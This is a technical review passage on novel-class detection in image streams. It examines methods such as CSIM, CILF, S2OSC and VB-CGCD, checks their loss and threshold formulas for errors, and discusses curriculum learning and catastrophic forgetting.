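CSIM, the system by Gao and colleagues that puts suspicious images in a buffer, comes from the same university group as RLCN. It uses a triplet loss based on ratios. For an anchor a, another image p of its class and an image n of a different class, it requires

(‖F(a) − F(n)‖ + 1) / (‖F(a) − F(p)‖ + 1) ≥ e^γ

If a triplet violates this, the loss is

log(‖F(a) − F(p)‖ + 1) + γ − log(‖F(a) − F(n)‖ + 1)

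and otherwise it is zero. With a fixed margin, every class has to keep the same distance from its neighbours. With a ratio, the required distance grows with the spread of the class. Gao and colleagues chose the ratio because they found that fixed margins compress classes too much, which leads to overfitting (learning details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones).

The default value, γ = 1, means that the ratio has to be at least 2.72. CSIM also scales every embedding to length 1, so no two can be more than 2 apart. Even if two images of the same class have the same embedding, an image of another class has to be at least 1.72 away. At most three points on a sphere of radius 1 can all be that far apart, because among any four, at least two are within 1.63 of each other.

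With four or more classes, the network therefore can't satisfy the condition for all triplets. Gao and colleagues don't mention this limit. The loss can still improve the embedding, because it continues to move it in the right direction, but γ doesn't guarantee a gap of any particular size.

The paper's rule for choosing triplets is meant to select "hard" ones, which still have a positive loss. But the formulas pick the closest image of the same class and the farthest image of another class, which would give the easiest triplets. "Closest" and "farthest" were probably swapped by mistake.

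**Thresholds.** CSIM has a one-versus-all output for each class and flags an image if its probability is below the threshold of every class. Gao and colleagues describe each threshold as a statistical lower bound on the average probability that the network gives to images of that class. Their formula is

threshold = average − t · s · √n

where s is the standard deviation of those probabilities, n is the number of images and t is a constant from a statistical table. A lower bound on an average should divide by √n, not multiply by it. Suppose the average is 0.95, s is 0.05, n is 200 and t is 1.65. The printed formula gives a threshold of −0.22, so the system would never flag anything.

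Dividing gives 0.944, which is also a poor threshold for single images because about 45% of the known images would fall below it if the probabilities followed a bell curve. The experiments clearly used something better than the printed formula. RLCN's paper has the same formula, so anyone reproducing either system should check the code.

CSIM asks for one label per cluster of flagged images, which also lets it correct false alarms. If the image sampled from a cluster turns out to be a cat, CSIM returns the cluster to the cat class. CSIM keeps up to 200 images per class and replaces the oldest first. It also stores images that it classifies with a probability above 0.99, using its predictions as pseudo-labels, so a truck confidently misclassified as an automobile could be stored with the automobiles.

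**Results.** The streams started with 30% of the classes known (three of the ten in CIFAR-10) and 1,000 labelled images for each known class. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. ECHO-D is a successor to ECSMiner that needs fewer labels. The table gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate, both as percentages averaged over ten simulated streams per dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (grey) | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST |
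|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSMiner | 100 / – | 66.57 / 1.10 | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| ECHO-D | 100 / – | 61.29 / 1.21 | 100 / – | 100 / – |
| SENC-MaS | 97.06 / 1.39 | 97.76 / 5.36 | 93.76 / 20.74 | 98.22 / 6.80 |
| CSIM | 54.68 / 0.60 | 30.41 / 0.10 | 52.59 / 0.11 | 21.06 / 0.39 |

CSIM did far better than the older methods, which found almost no novel images on datasets other than MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it caught about 45% of the novel images with a false-alarm rate of 0.60%. The paper doesn't state whether errors were counted before or after the label queries. If they were counted afterwards, people had already corrected many of the false alarms, and the detector alone would have a higher rate.

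Overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.3% for CSIM, 43.9% for SENC-MaS and 28.3% for ECSMiner. However, accuracy is a poor measure of novel-class detection. On MNIST, ECSMiner missed two-thirds of the novel digits but had an accuracy of 93.3%, close to CSIM's 94.3%. ECSMiner received the true label of every image in the stream, so it could learn a new digit even after failing to flag it.

It's harder to tell which part of CSIM is responsible for its results, because the older methods worked on raw pixel values and so lacked both a learned embedding and the triplet loss. Gao and colleagues also had to write their own version of SENC-MaS because no fully working code was available.

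On Fashion-MNIST, CSIM's miss rate was 56.4% without convolutional layers, 52.6% with one and 52.5% with two. ECSMiner's was 100%, so convolution explains only a small part of CSIM's advantage. Most of that advantage presumably comes from the trained embedding, the one-versus-all outputs or the clustering stage, but the researchers didn't test CSIM without the triplet loss.

The network was also weak. It had only one convolutional layer and used grey images. Trained on 40% of the images, it reached 43% accuracy in ordinary classification of all ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the ResNets described earlier exceeded 90%. CSIM's miss rate is therefore the result of a small network from 2018, and a deeper network might have found more of the novel images.

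### CPE and embedding confusion

CPE (2019), a convolutional prototype ensemble for streams, comes from the same five researchers as RLCN. According to Yang and colleagues, it updates its prototypes as the stream goes on and can learn new classes once they have labels. But it treats all the novel images in a window as one class, so Yang and colleagues had to add a clustering step that divides the flagged images to compare it with CILF on windows with several novel classes.

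They also used CPE to illustrate embedding confusion, their term for the mixing of novel and known images in the same region of the embedding. They trained it on five classes and plotted the embeddings of test images from those classes and two novel ones. On MNIST, the novel digits formed their own groups, but on CIFAR-10, the novel images were mixed with the known ones. The novel CIFAR-10 classes were numbers 5 and 6, which in the dataset's usual order are dogs and frogs, and the known classes included cats and deer. A detector based on the counterfactual images of Neal and colleagues had the same problem.

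If dogs lie among the cats in the embedding, they harm the novelty score and also distort the prototypes whenever the system recomputes these from unlabelled images. Suppose 90 cats have an average position of 0 along some direction and 30 dogs have an average position of 2. If the system takes them all for cats, it moves the cat prototype to 0.5, closer to the dogs, and the next batch of dogs will look even more like cats.

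The evidence for embedding confusion comes mostly from t-SNE plots, which arrange points on a plane so that near neighbours in the embedding stay close together. Distances between groups in these plots are unreliable, so we can't judge from a visible gap how well a distance threshold would work. Li and colleagues' AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, on a network whose known classes included cats but not dogs, is firmer evidence that the problem exists, though the network had ordinary training.

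Yang and colleagues plot CIFAR-10 with 800 images per class, and the groups are more distinct for CILF than for CPE. They credit the prototype loss for the separation and the later clustering stage for the compactness of the new classes. But the plots were made after CILF had adapted its network to the unlabelled images in the window, including the novel ones, so they can't show that a prototype loss alone prevents confusion when a new class first appears.

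### What compact classes may discard

A more fundamental problem is that these losses can remove the features needed to detect a novel class. To place all cats at nearly the same point, a network has to discard whatever differs between them, such as fur colour, pose and background. The losses also don't reward features that none of the known classes require. Suppose the network is trained on automobiles and cats but not trucks. Wheels and windows are enough to tell automobiles from cats, so the network can ignore the cargo bed. It then places a truck next to the automobile prototype, and making the automobile cluster more compact doesn't move the truck away.

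In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed a related explanation for how deep detectors work, the familiarity hypothesis. They argue that successful logit-based scores detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. For example, a network trained only on vehicles might produce low logits for a picture of a frog because the picture contains no wheels or wings.

This would explain why such scores often work, but it also predicts failures. If a photograph shows a known object next to a novel one, the familiar features are present, so the score stays low. Dietterich and Guyer reviewed earlier results and ran their own experiments, which they regard as strong support for the hypothesis.

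The hypothesis concerns logits, but it is also relevant to distance losses. If a novel image activates few of the learned features, as a frog might when the known classes are vehicles, it may well land between the compact known classes, where the wider gaps make it easier to flag. Wider gaps don't help when the image activates the same features as a known class, as a truck might when automobiles are known, because it then lands inside that class.

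However, pushing classes apart can also force a network to learn more features, because it has to use every reliable difference between them. For example, a network trained to distinguish automobiles from pickup trucks has to represent the cargo bed, which might help it recognise a lorry as new. Whether a loss discards more useful features than it adds therefore has to be tested, and the answer probably depends on which classes are known.

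RLCN's results suggest that the net effect can be positive, since its miss rate on CIFAR-10 was about 9 percentage points below that of both softmax and DOC. They are also weak evidence that too much compression is harmful. The contrastive loss, which pulls images of a class toward a single point, missed more novel images than RLCN's looser limits on four of the five datasets and almost the same number on MNIST. The differences were small, however, and could mean only that RLCN's margins suited these datasets better. Wang and colleagues also report overfitting when τ was too large, and Gao and colleagues report the same for γ.

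Later prototype methods address some of these weaknesses. CIDER (Ming et al., 2022) scales all embeddings to length 1, pulls each image's embedding toward its class prototype, and pushes the prototypes apart so that they point in different directions.

The fixed length prevents the long strips. An embedding of length 1 can move sideways only if its component along its prototype shrinks, which increases the loss. Suppose that, in a plane, the cat prototype is (1, 0) and the dog prototype is (−1, 0). A cat at (1, 0) has similarities of 1 and −1 to them, a difference of 2. If it moves sideways to (0.6, 0.8), the similarities become 0.6 and −0.6, so the difference falls to 1.2 and the loss rises. In CILF's unscaled embedding, the same sideways movement would not increase L_intra. Müller and Hein's finding that scaling embeddings to a common length improves Mahalanobis distance is consistent with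 this explanation.

In 2024, Lu and colleagues introduced PALM, which gives each class several prototypes, so cars seen from the front and from the side don't have to share one. The method responds directly to the worry about excessive compression and revives an idea from convolutional prototype learning. In their tests on CIFAR-100, PALM detected unfamiliar images better than CIDER.

Most of those tests used images such as house numbers, textures and scenes, which differ greatly from the known classes. The results are therefore more informative about detecting dissimilar classes, such as frogs among vehicles, than similar ones, such as trucks among automobiles. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also found that many detectors got worse when the training method changed, so a developer who adopts a prototype loss should retest the novelty score on the new embedding, preferably with held-out classes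 that closely resemble the known ones.

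## Curriculum clustering of unlabelled images

CILF's prototype loss organises the embedding around the known classes, but it can't use images of novel classes because none have arrived yet. When a window contains both known and novel classes, CILF therefore trains the network further on that window. It clusters the images and uses each image's cluster as its class label. This can separate images that the old embedding mixed. However, some of these pseudo-labels are wrong. If the network mistakes a truck for an automobile, training on that label moves the truck even closer to the automobiles.

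Suppose a window contains 900 images of known classes, plus 60 images of trucks and 40 of ships, which are both novel classes. The method has to sort the images and also determine that there are two novel classes.

### Deep embedded and deep transfer clustering

K-means clusters images in a fixed embedding, while deep embedded clustering adjusts the embedding as well as the cluster centres. Han, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2019), in *Learning to Discover Novel Visual Categories via Deep Transfer Clustering*, point out that a network trained only to reduce the k-means distances would collapse the images onto their nearest centres. Deep embedded clustering avoids this by starting with soft assignments and sharpening them slowly.

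In its simplest form, the probability that image i belongs to cluster k is

p(k | i) = [1 / (1 + ‖z_i − μ_k‖²)] / sum over m of [1 / (1 + ‖z_i − μ_m‖²)]

where z_i is the embedding of the image and μ_k is the centre of the cluster. An image at squared distances of 1 and 2 from two centres has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The method then computes a sharper target,

q(k | i) ∝ p(k | i)² / sum over all images j of p(k | j)

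scales the values so that they sum to 1, and trains the network and the centres to match them. If the two clusters are equally large, the targets for this image are 0.69 and 0.31.

After each pass through the images, the method computes new targets from the new probabilities. If training matched every target exactly, a probability of 0.6 would become 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. This happens whether or not the image belongs in that cluster, so a weak assignment to the wrong cluster can become nearly certain.

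Dividing by cluster size keeps one cluster from absorbing everything, but it favours small clusters. If the probabilities for the first cluster add up to 300 and those for the second to 100, the image's targets become 0.43 and 0.57, which now favour the second cluster. This is reasonable when all classes are about equally common, but in a window with 900 images of known classes and 60 of trucks, it could push known images into the truck cluster.

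Han and colleagues' extension, deep transfer clustering, starts from a network trained on labelled images of other classes. It adds a layer that reduces the embedding to as many dimensions as there are novel classes. One version also penalises the squared difference between the predictions for an image and for a cropped or flipped copy of it.

A ResNet-18 trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer) was used to group unlabelled images of the other five. Accuracy was the share of images in the right group, after matching groups to classes in the most favourable way. K-means on the initial embedding reached 65.5%, clustering with further training reached 74.9%, and adding the consistency penalty raised this to 87.5%. The penalty helped more than the clustering itself, perhaps because a wrong guess often depends on details that a crop or a flip removes. On CIFAR-100,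 though, the penalty lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 70.6%.

Some of the remaining errors had an obvious cause. The network grouped trucks parked by the sea with ships, and horses' heads with dogs. More training on the same guesses would probably reinforce such errors.

A stream window is also harder to cluster than the images in this test, because the test images all came from novel classes of equal size and the researchers gave the method the correct number of classes, five.

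### How CILF clusters a window

CILF has to deal with known images too, so it starts by estimating how well each image fits the known classes. It uses the network from the previous time step to compute

u(x) = −sum over c of y_c · log p(class c)

where y_c is 1 for the image's class and 0 for all the others. A stream image has no label, so y presumably stands for the predicted class, in which case u is minus the logarithm of the largest probability. CILF then gives the image the weight

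w(x) = (u(x) − γ)²

With γ = 0.5, for example:

| Largest probability | u | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.30 |

Images that clearly match a known class or clearly match none get a large weight, while doubtful ones get almost no weight.

Yang and colleagues don't give the value of γ, although it determines which images count as doubtful. The right value probably changes during the stream, because the maximum of u is the logarithm of the number of known classes, or 1.10 for three classes and 2.30 for ten. Since the prototype probability doesn't depend on overall distance, an image far from every prototype can still have a u near zero and be treated as a clear example of a known class.

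**Initial prototypes.** CILF runs k-means with these weights to place a prototype for each known class and for each of K supposed novel classes. Each novel prototype is the weighted mean of its cluster, while each known prototype moves only a fifth of the way towards its cluster's weighted mean, because CILF applies the same running average as in its initial training.

This protects the known classes. In the earlier example, 30 dogs among 90 cats shifted the mean of the cat cluster by 0.5. The cat prototype now shifts by only 0.1, and by less if the dogs have low weights. Novel prototypes lack this protection because they have no old position. If 10 cats at position 0 end up in a cluster with 30 dogs at position 2, and all have the same weight, the dog prototype starts at 1.5 instead of 2.

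**Pacing.** CILF next sorts the images from easy to hard and trains on a growing share of them. For batch number l and a window of N images, the number of images in use is

h(l) = min(v · δ^⌊l/φ⌋, 1) · N

where ⌊l/φ⌋ is l/φ rounded down. CILF uses v = 0.2, δ = 3 and φ = 10. If the window has 10,000 images and the numbering starts at 0, then:

- Batches 0 to 9 use the easiest 20%, or 2,000 images.
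- Batches 10 to 19 use 0.2 × 3 = 60%, or 6,000 images.
- From batch 20 on, 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 exceeds the maximum of 1, so CILF uses all 10,000.

The function comes from Hacohen and Weinshall's *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019). They draw batches of a constant size at random from the images in use, whereas Yang and colleagues describe each batch as containing all of them. If CILF draws 128 images at a time, as in its initial training, one pass takes about 78 batches, and the restriction to easier images ends after 20. The curriculum would then be fairly mild, since over the whole pass the network would see each of the easiest 2,000 images about twice as often as each of the hardest 4,000.

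Yang and colleagues sort the images in ascending order of a "scoring function", but they don't specify whether this is u or w. Sorting by ascending u puts the images closest to the known classes first, so the first 2,000 might include hardly any trucks. Sorting by ascending w puts the most doubtful images first, which is the opposite of a curriculum. Sorting by descending w would put the clearest images of both kinds first, which best fits the stated aim, but the text says the order is ascending.

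Hacohen and Weinshall also warn that each subset should contain the classes in their original proportions, to avoid bias. CILF can't ensure this because the images are unlabelled. It could balance the pseudo-labels instead, but Yang and colleagues don't mention doing so.

**Fine-tuning.** The training loss is

L = L_intra + λ₁ · L_inter + λ₂ · R

The first two terms are CILF's prototype and triplet losses, computed with pseudo-labels instead of true labels. R is the sum of squared distances between the old and new prototypes of the known classes, so it penalizes moving them. Both λ₁ and λ₂ are 1. After each pass, CILF updates the prototypes and gives every image the pseudo-label of its nearest prototype. It treats an image as novel if that prototype belongs to a novel cluster, so it needs no threshold, unlike the detectors that use a novelty score.

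The triplet term can be very harmful when a pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose CILF has put one truck in the automobile cluster and the other trucks in a novel cluster. The triplet term then treats an automobile as the misplaced truck's same-class image, and the nearest image from another class is probably a truck. The loss pulls the misplaced truck towards the automobile and pushes it away from the other truck.

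True labels could counteract this, but the loss as printed uses only images from the window. CILF uses its stored labelled images later, when it updates the network after the label queries. During clustering, R is the only term that ties the network to what it learned from true labels.

### Choosing the number of classes

All of this assumes a value for K. CILF finds one by repeating the whole procedure for each K from 0 to some maximum and comparing the clusters with the silhouette index. For one image the index is

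s(x) = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other images in its cluster, and b is the average distance to the images of the nearest other cluster. It has the same form as ECSMiner's q-NSC score. If a truck is on average 2 units from the other trucks and 5 from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6.

The index also falls when K is too high. If CILF splits the trucks into two clusters, the nearest other cluster also consists of trucks. The distances might then be a = 1.8 and b = 2.2, which lowers the silhouette to 0.18. An image closer to another cluster than to its own has a negative silhouette.

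CILF adds up the silhouette values of all the images in the window. In the window with 900 known images, 60 trucks and 40 ships, the novel images contribute only a tenth of the terms, so the difference between one novel cluster and two may be hard to see in the total.

Yang and colleagues also give two different rules for choosing K. In the text, they choose the value where the curve of the index bends most sharply, but in their summary of the algorithm, they choose the value with the best index. Suppose the average silhouette is 0.30, 0.42, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 for K = 0 to 4. The highest value is at K = 3, but the sharpest bend is at K = 2, where the increase per step drops from 0.08 to 0.01. A bend also needs a value on either side, so the bend rule could never choose K = 0 and would report a novel class in every window.

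CILF's fine-tuning also causes a problem for both rules. CILF fine-tunes a separate network for each K, which makes whatever clusters the network was given more compact, so the index partly measures how well the network has learned its pseudo-labels. A network trained to split the trucks into two groups may succeed, and the index will then look good for the wrong K.

Han and colleagues avoid this by estimating the number of classes before any training on the clusters. They also use labels as a check:

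1. They set aside some labelled classes as "probes", keep them out of the network's training, and add their images to the unlabelled ones.
2. They run k-means for many values of K. They fix most of the probe classes to their true clusters but treat the rest as if they were unlabelled.
3. They find the K that best recovers these hidden probe classes and the K with the best silhouette on the truly unlabelled images, and average the two.
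4. They run k-means once more with this number, and drop any cluster much smaller than the largest one, for example below 1% of its size.

For three sets of 30 ImageNet classes, the estimated numbers of classes were 34, 31 and 32. For ten CIFAR-100 classes, the estimate was 11. For alphabets of 20 to 47 handwritten characters, the estimate was off by 4.6 on average. The errors lowered accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 78.3% with the true numbers to 77.6% with the estimated ones.

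However, the procedure needs enough labelled classes to set some aside as probes. Han and colleagues had 82 probe classes for ImageNet and 10 for CIFAR-100, but a network that starts a CIFAR-10 stream with three or five known classes can hardly spare any. The final step could also discard a novel class that has just begun to appear.

Searching over K takes a lot of computation in CILF. For a window of 10,000 images, a maximum K of 10 requires 11 rounds of fine-tuning, each ending with a comparison of nearly 50 million image pairs. Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that CILF was the fastest of five deep methods. They explain that the others need an additional clustering step, which embedding confusion slows down. Their list of settings doesn't include the maximum K, so this is hard to check.

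CILF also can't flag anything until the window is full. This is fine for sorting a photo collection overnight, but a driverless car can't wait for 10,000 images before it reacts to an unfamiliar object.

### Does it help to train on easy images first?

Yang and colleagues didn't test CILF without its curriculum, so the case for it rests mostly on other research.

Hacohen and Weinshall study ordinary training, where every image has its true label and only the order of the images changes. In their "self-taught" version, they train a network normally, use its confidence to rank the training images, and then retrain it from scratch, starting with the images ranked easiest. They also try rankings from a larger network trained on ImageNet.

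One experiment used the ImageNet ranking to train a medium-sized network on 3,000 CIFAR-100 images of five kinds of small mammal. Over 50 runs, the curriculum led to faster learning and higher final accuracy. A control with the same pacing but a random order did about as well as ordinary training, so the gains seemed to come from the ranking. They were larger on harder tasks.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *When Do Curricula Work?* after training more than 25,000 networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they combined 180 pacing functions with three orders: easy first, hard first and random. Many combinations beat the average of ordinary training, but the best of 180 attempts will usually look good by luck alone. They therefore also took the best of 180 groups of ordinary runs, and no curriculum was significantly better than that. On CIFAR-10, the best average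 accuracy came from a random order.

Curricula did help in two situations, one of which was very short training. On CIFAR-100, easy-first training was better when it lasted about one or five passes through the data, but not when it lasted 50. This could apply to CILF if it fine-tunes only briefly on each window. The advantage may be fragile, though. In *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026), a larger training budget reversed four of six differences between training orders and left the other two indistinguishable from noise.

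The other situation was wrong labels, which is closer to CILF's problem. Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and easy-first training won by a wide margin at every level. With 20% and 60% of the labels scrambled, the best pacing functions in effect ignored the mislabelled images throughout training. At 40%, the researchers hadn't tried a function that did this. The benefit seems to come from leaving out bad labels, so it may not carry over to CILF, whose pacing brings every image back after 20 batches.

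Errors in pseudo-labels also affect the difficulty ranking differently from random label errors. If a photograph of a cat is randomly relabelled "bridge", a network trained on other cats will give that label a low probability, so the image ranks as hard. A pseudo-label comes from the network's own predictions, so it agrees with them even when it is wrong. If a dog image lies very close to the cat prototype, CILF labels it "cat" with high confidence and may rank it among the easiest images, which the curriculum trains on first.

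CILF's ranking is weaker than Hacohen and Weinshall's self-taught one for a similar reason. Their network is first trained on the true labels of the images it ranks, whereas CILF's network has had no labels for any novel class in the window, so how easy it rates an image depends entirely on the known classes.

There is also evidence that curricula fail when the data are too difficult. In the simulations of *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024), a curriculum beat random order at moderate noise but stopped helping at high noise, where uninformative features dominated the network's predictions. CILF introduced its curriculum to handle badly mixed embeddings, which may pose a similar problem.

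The weights may be the stronger part of CILF's design, since they give doubtful images little influence on the first prototypes. Given Wu and colleagues' results, it would also make sense to exclude such images from fine-tuning.

### S2OSC and the most clearly novel images

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *S2OSC*, do something closer to this. Their method, whose name stands for semi-supervised open set classification, collects the images that look most clearly novel and uses them as training examples of a single "novel" class. It works as follows:

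1. **Rank the images.** A ResNet-34 trained on the known classes scores each unlabelled image by w = u + λ · d. Here u is the entropy of its class probabilities, which is high when they are evenly spread, and d is the squared distance from its embedding to the nearest class mean.
2. **Pick the examples.** S2OSC labels the 300 images with the highest scores as novel. It adds 300 stored images from each known class.
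3. **Train a new network.** A ResNet-18 starts from scratch on these images and the remaining unlabelled ones. It uses its own guess on an unlabelled image only if it gives that guess a probability of at least 0.85, and it has to make the same prediction for a flipped or shifted copy. The original network acts as a teacher by supplying target probabilities for the known classes.
4. **Split the novel class.** K-means divides the images that the new network classifies as novel. S2OSC doesn't estimate how many classes there are.

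CILF's probabilities don't measure how far an image is from the known classes overall. The distance in the ranking does, so an image far from every known class gets a high score even if one class is clearly the nearest. In practice, distance may dominate the ranking, because λ is 1 and a squared distance has no upper limit, while the entropy can't exceed 1.61 with five known classes.

S2OSC also assumes, unlike CILF, that the unlabelled images include at least 300 novel ones. If a window has only 100, at least 200 of the 300 "novel" labels are wrong, and if it has none, all of them are. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried selecting 50, 300, 1,000 and 2,000 images and found that accuracy peaked at 300, because larger selections included more known images. They chose 300 using results that a real system wouldn't have.

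In one test, the known classes were airplanes, cats, deer, automobiles and trucks, and the novel class was dogs. Most of the images S2OSC selected were of dogs, often shown in full, but some were of unusual cats. The dog images it missed were often unclear or showed only a head. The new network therefore has to learn to recognise these harder dogs from the unlabelled images.

With one novel CIFAR-10 class, S2OSC reached 84.7% overall accuracy, compared with 50.2% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 78.6% without the unlabelled images, and to 81.7% when the original network was trained further instead of starting afresh. Using a triplet loss, which CILF also applies to its pseudo-labels, caused the biggest drop, to 67.5%. This is a good reason to test CILF without the triplet term, though it doesn't prove that the term harms CILF, whose network and training differ.

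The results with several novel classes are less impressive than they look. The table gives the F-measure for separating novel images from known ones on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the F-measure for labelling every image as novel. It assumes that the test set contained all the images of the novel classes and a third of those of the five known classes, as Yang and colleagues' description suggests.

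| Novel classes | S2OSC | Best rival | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.853 | 0.383 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.632 | 0.554 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.858 | 0.689 | 0.86 |

S2OSC does far better than flagging every image as novel when there is one novel class, worse when there are three, and about the same when there are five. The researchers suggest that it recovers from three to five classes because the selection then contains fewer confused images. A simpler explanation is that novel images make up a larger share of the test set, about 75% with five classes, which raises the F-measure of almost any detector that flags many images.

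The stream version of S2OSC averaged 66.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when novel classes arrived one at a time, and 44.4% when several could arrive together. The researchers attribute part of the decline to the fixed selection of 300 images, which includes more images from known classes as the number of known classes grows. After each window, people supply the true labels of the images that this version classifies as novel, as they do for CILF.

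### Continual discovery with a frozen network

Later research often starts from a large pretrained network. In generalized category discovery, one unlabelled collection mixes known and novel classes. Many methods for this task use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of altered copies of one image together and pushes those of different images apart. In the continual version, the unlabelled images arrive over several sessions, much like CILF's windows, but nobody answers label queries between sessions. The system has to treat the groups it forms as classes, so errors can accumulate.

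Dai and Chauhan (2025) argue in *Continual Generalized Category Discovery* that training the network on pseudo-labels makes this worse, because each wrong label also distorts the embedding. Their method, VB-CGCD, adapts a pretrained vision transformer to the initial labelled images and then freezes it, so an image's embedding never changes. After that, the system learns only a mean and a covariance matrix for each class.

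In each session, VB-CGCD first clusters the unlabelled images and fits a provisional Gaussian to each cluster. It then reassigns each image to the closest distribution by Mahalanobis distance, considering both the provisional distributions and the stored ones for older classes. Finally, it refits the new distributions with a method that gives outliers little influence.

This second look can correct errors for typical members of known classes, but it can fail for unusual ones. Suppose that, along one direction, the stored cat class has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new cluster contains mostly dogs but also some cats, so its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2. A cat at 0.5 is 0.5 standard deviations from the cat mean and 1.25 from the new cluster's mean, so it returns to the cat class. An unusual cat at 1.5 is 1.5 standard deviations from the cat mean but only 0.75 from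 the new cluster's mean, so it stays in the new cluster.

Dai and Chauhan tested the method on a benchmark where only 10% of the classes had labels at the start and the rest arrived over nine sessions. Accuracy after the last session was 67.86%, against 38.55% for the best earlier method. On standard benchmarks, the average gain in final accuracy was 15.21 percentage points. These figures can't be compared directly with those for CILF or S2OSC, which used no large pretrained model and received true labels after each window.

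The main experiments assume that every session brings the same, known number of new classes. Dai and Chauhan argue that existing methods can estimate this number, and describe an extension that uses the silhouette index. Because the embedding is frozen, the index can compare different numbers of clusters in the same embedding, which CILF can't do. But a frozen network can't learn to separate classes that it has placed together.

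### Discovery one image at a time

VB-CGCD still needs a batch of images to cluster. In on-the-fly category discovery, the system must instead assign each image to a known or new class as soon as it arrives.

Du and colleagues introduced an early design for this task in 2023. It replaces clusters with short binary codes. The network computes a few numbers for each image and keeps only their signs, and images with the same pattern of signs form a class. Twelve numbers give 4,096 possible patterns, so nobody has to specify the number of novel classes in advance. If an image of a truck produces a pattern that no known class has, the system can create a new class for it immediately.

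A difference in a single sign can wrongly split a class. If one of the 12 numbers is close to zero for trucks, slight differences in lighting may make it positive for some trucks and negative for others, and the system will report two classes. A clustering method could detect that the two groups nearly overlap, but a system that decides from one image cannot make this comparison. Longer codes can distinguish more classes but create more chances for such a split.

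## Learning new classes without forgetting old ones

Flagging an image only sets it aside. Before trucks can become a known class, a person has to label some truck images and the network has to train on them. This training can undo what the network learned earlier.

Forgetting is the loss of accuracy on earlier classes after training on later ones. If a network recognises 90% of cats just after learning them but only 60% after learning trucks, its forgetting on cats is 30 percentage points. *Continual Novelty Detection* (Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2021) also defines forgetting for single images, counting an image as forgotten if the network classified it correctly just after learning its class but gets it wrong now.

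### Why new images alone cause forgetting

Suppose the network gives a truck image probabilities of 0.5 for automobile, 0.3 for cat and 0.2 for truck. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that class, minus 1 for the true class, so the derivatives here are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.8. A training step therefore lowers the automobile and cat logits and raises the truck logit. The step changes weights that all images share, so it also changes the logits of a cat photograph. Cat images in the same batch would push the cat logit back up, but if the batch contains only trucks, the network could reach almost zero loss by predicting truck for every image.

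CILF has no separate output layer, but it has the same problem, because moving every embedding towards the truck prototype would also reduce the loss on trucks.

De Lange and Tuytelaars (2020), in *Continual Prototype Evolution*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, with two classes arriving at a time. A network that trained only on the newest images ended with 18.6% accuracy over all ten classes, close to the 20% it would get by classifying only the last two correctly. When the same images were shuffled and again shown once each, accuracy was 62.3%, so the low accuracy was due to the order of the images.

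### CILF's update

After the label queries, CILF trains on two sets of images with true labels: the new ones from the window and a small memory of old ones. The loss has the same three parts as in the clustering stage, but the prototype loss, L_intra, now includes a second sum, which runs over the stored images only. As Yang and colleagues print it, the formula amounts to

L_intra = −sum over new and stored images of log p(true class) + sum over stored images and classes of q(c) · log p(c)

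Here p(c) is the probability that the network being trained gives to class c, and q(c) is the probability that the previous network gave it. The second sum is meant to be a distillation loss, which trains a network to reproduce another network's outputs. If the previous network gave a stored cat photograph 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the new network should give the same probabilities. These preserve more information than the label "cat" because they include how much the photograph resembles a dog.

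The printed distillation term lacks the minus sign that a cross-entropy needs. With the sign, the loss for this photograph is 0.61 if the new network also gives 0.7 and 0.3, and 0.95 if it gives 0.3 and 0.7, so training pushes the network towards the earlier scores. Without it, the values are −0.61 and −0.95, so training would push the network away from those scores, and the loss could fall without limit as p(cat) approached zero. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes the term as reproducing the earlier scores, and CILF forgot no more than any of the methods it was compared with in the paper's tests. An implementation based on the printed formula would need the sign added.

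In the printed algorithm, R, the penalty on moving the prototypes of known classes, can't influence the training. CILF updates its prototypes only after each pass through the images, so R is constant during a pass and its gradient with respect to the network's weights is zero. The same applies in the clustering stage. The term would work if the code recomputed the prototypes from each batch or learned them by gradient descent.

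CILF divides its fixed-size memory equally among the known classes. If the memory holds 2,000 images and there are five classes, each class has 400. When trucks are added as a sixth class, CILF randomly removes 67 images from each old class and stores 333 images of trucks. With ten classes, each has only 200 images, so the memory protects less against forgetting as classes are added.

### Prototypes that go stale

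A stored prototype is a fixed point in the embedding space, but every update to the network moves the embeddings of images. Suppose the cat prototype is at (0, 0) and the dog prototype is at (4, 0), and learning trucks shifts all embeddings by (3, 0). The average cat is now at (3, 0), which is 3 units from the cat prototype but only 1 from the dog prototype, so the system classifies it as a dog. The average dog is now at (7, 0), 3 units from the nearest prototype, and may look novel. The network still separates cats from dogs as well as before, and the errors arise only because the stored prototypes are out of date.

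An older method, iCaRL, recomputes every prototype from its stored images after learning each group of classes. De Lange and Tuytelaars consider this too slow for a stream in which the system has to make predictions at any moment. In their method, CoPE, each training batch contains ten new images and ten from a memory that gives every class equal space. CoPE updates its prototypes with the same kind of running average as CILF, but after every batch instead of every pass. It then rescales them to length 1, like all its embeddings. The weight of the old prototype, α, is close to 1 because a batch contains only a few images of each class. If α is 0.99 and a class mean moves to a new position and stays there, the prototype covers about 63% of the distance in 100 updates, ignoring the rescaling. The prototypes therefore lag behind changes in the network, but they keep updating even for classes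 that no longer appear in the stream, because the batches still include stored images of those classes.

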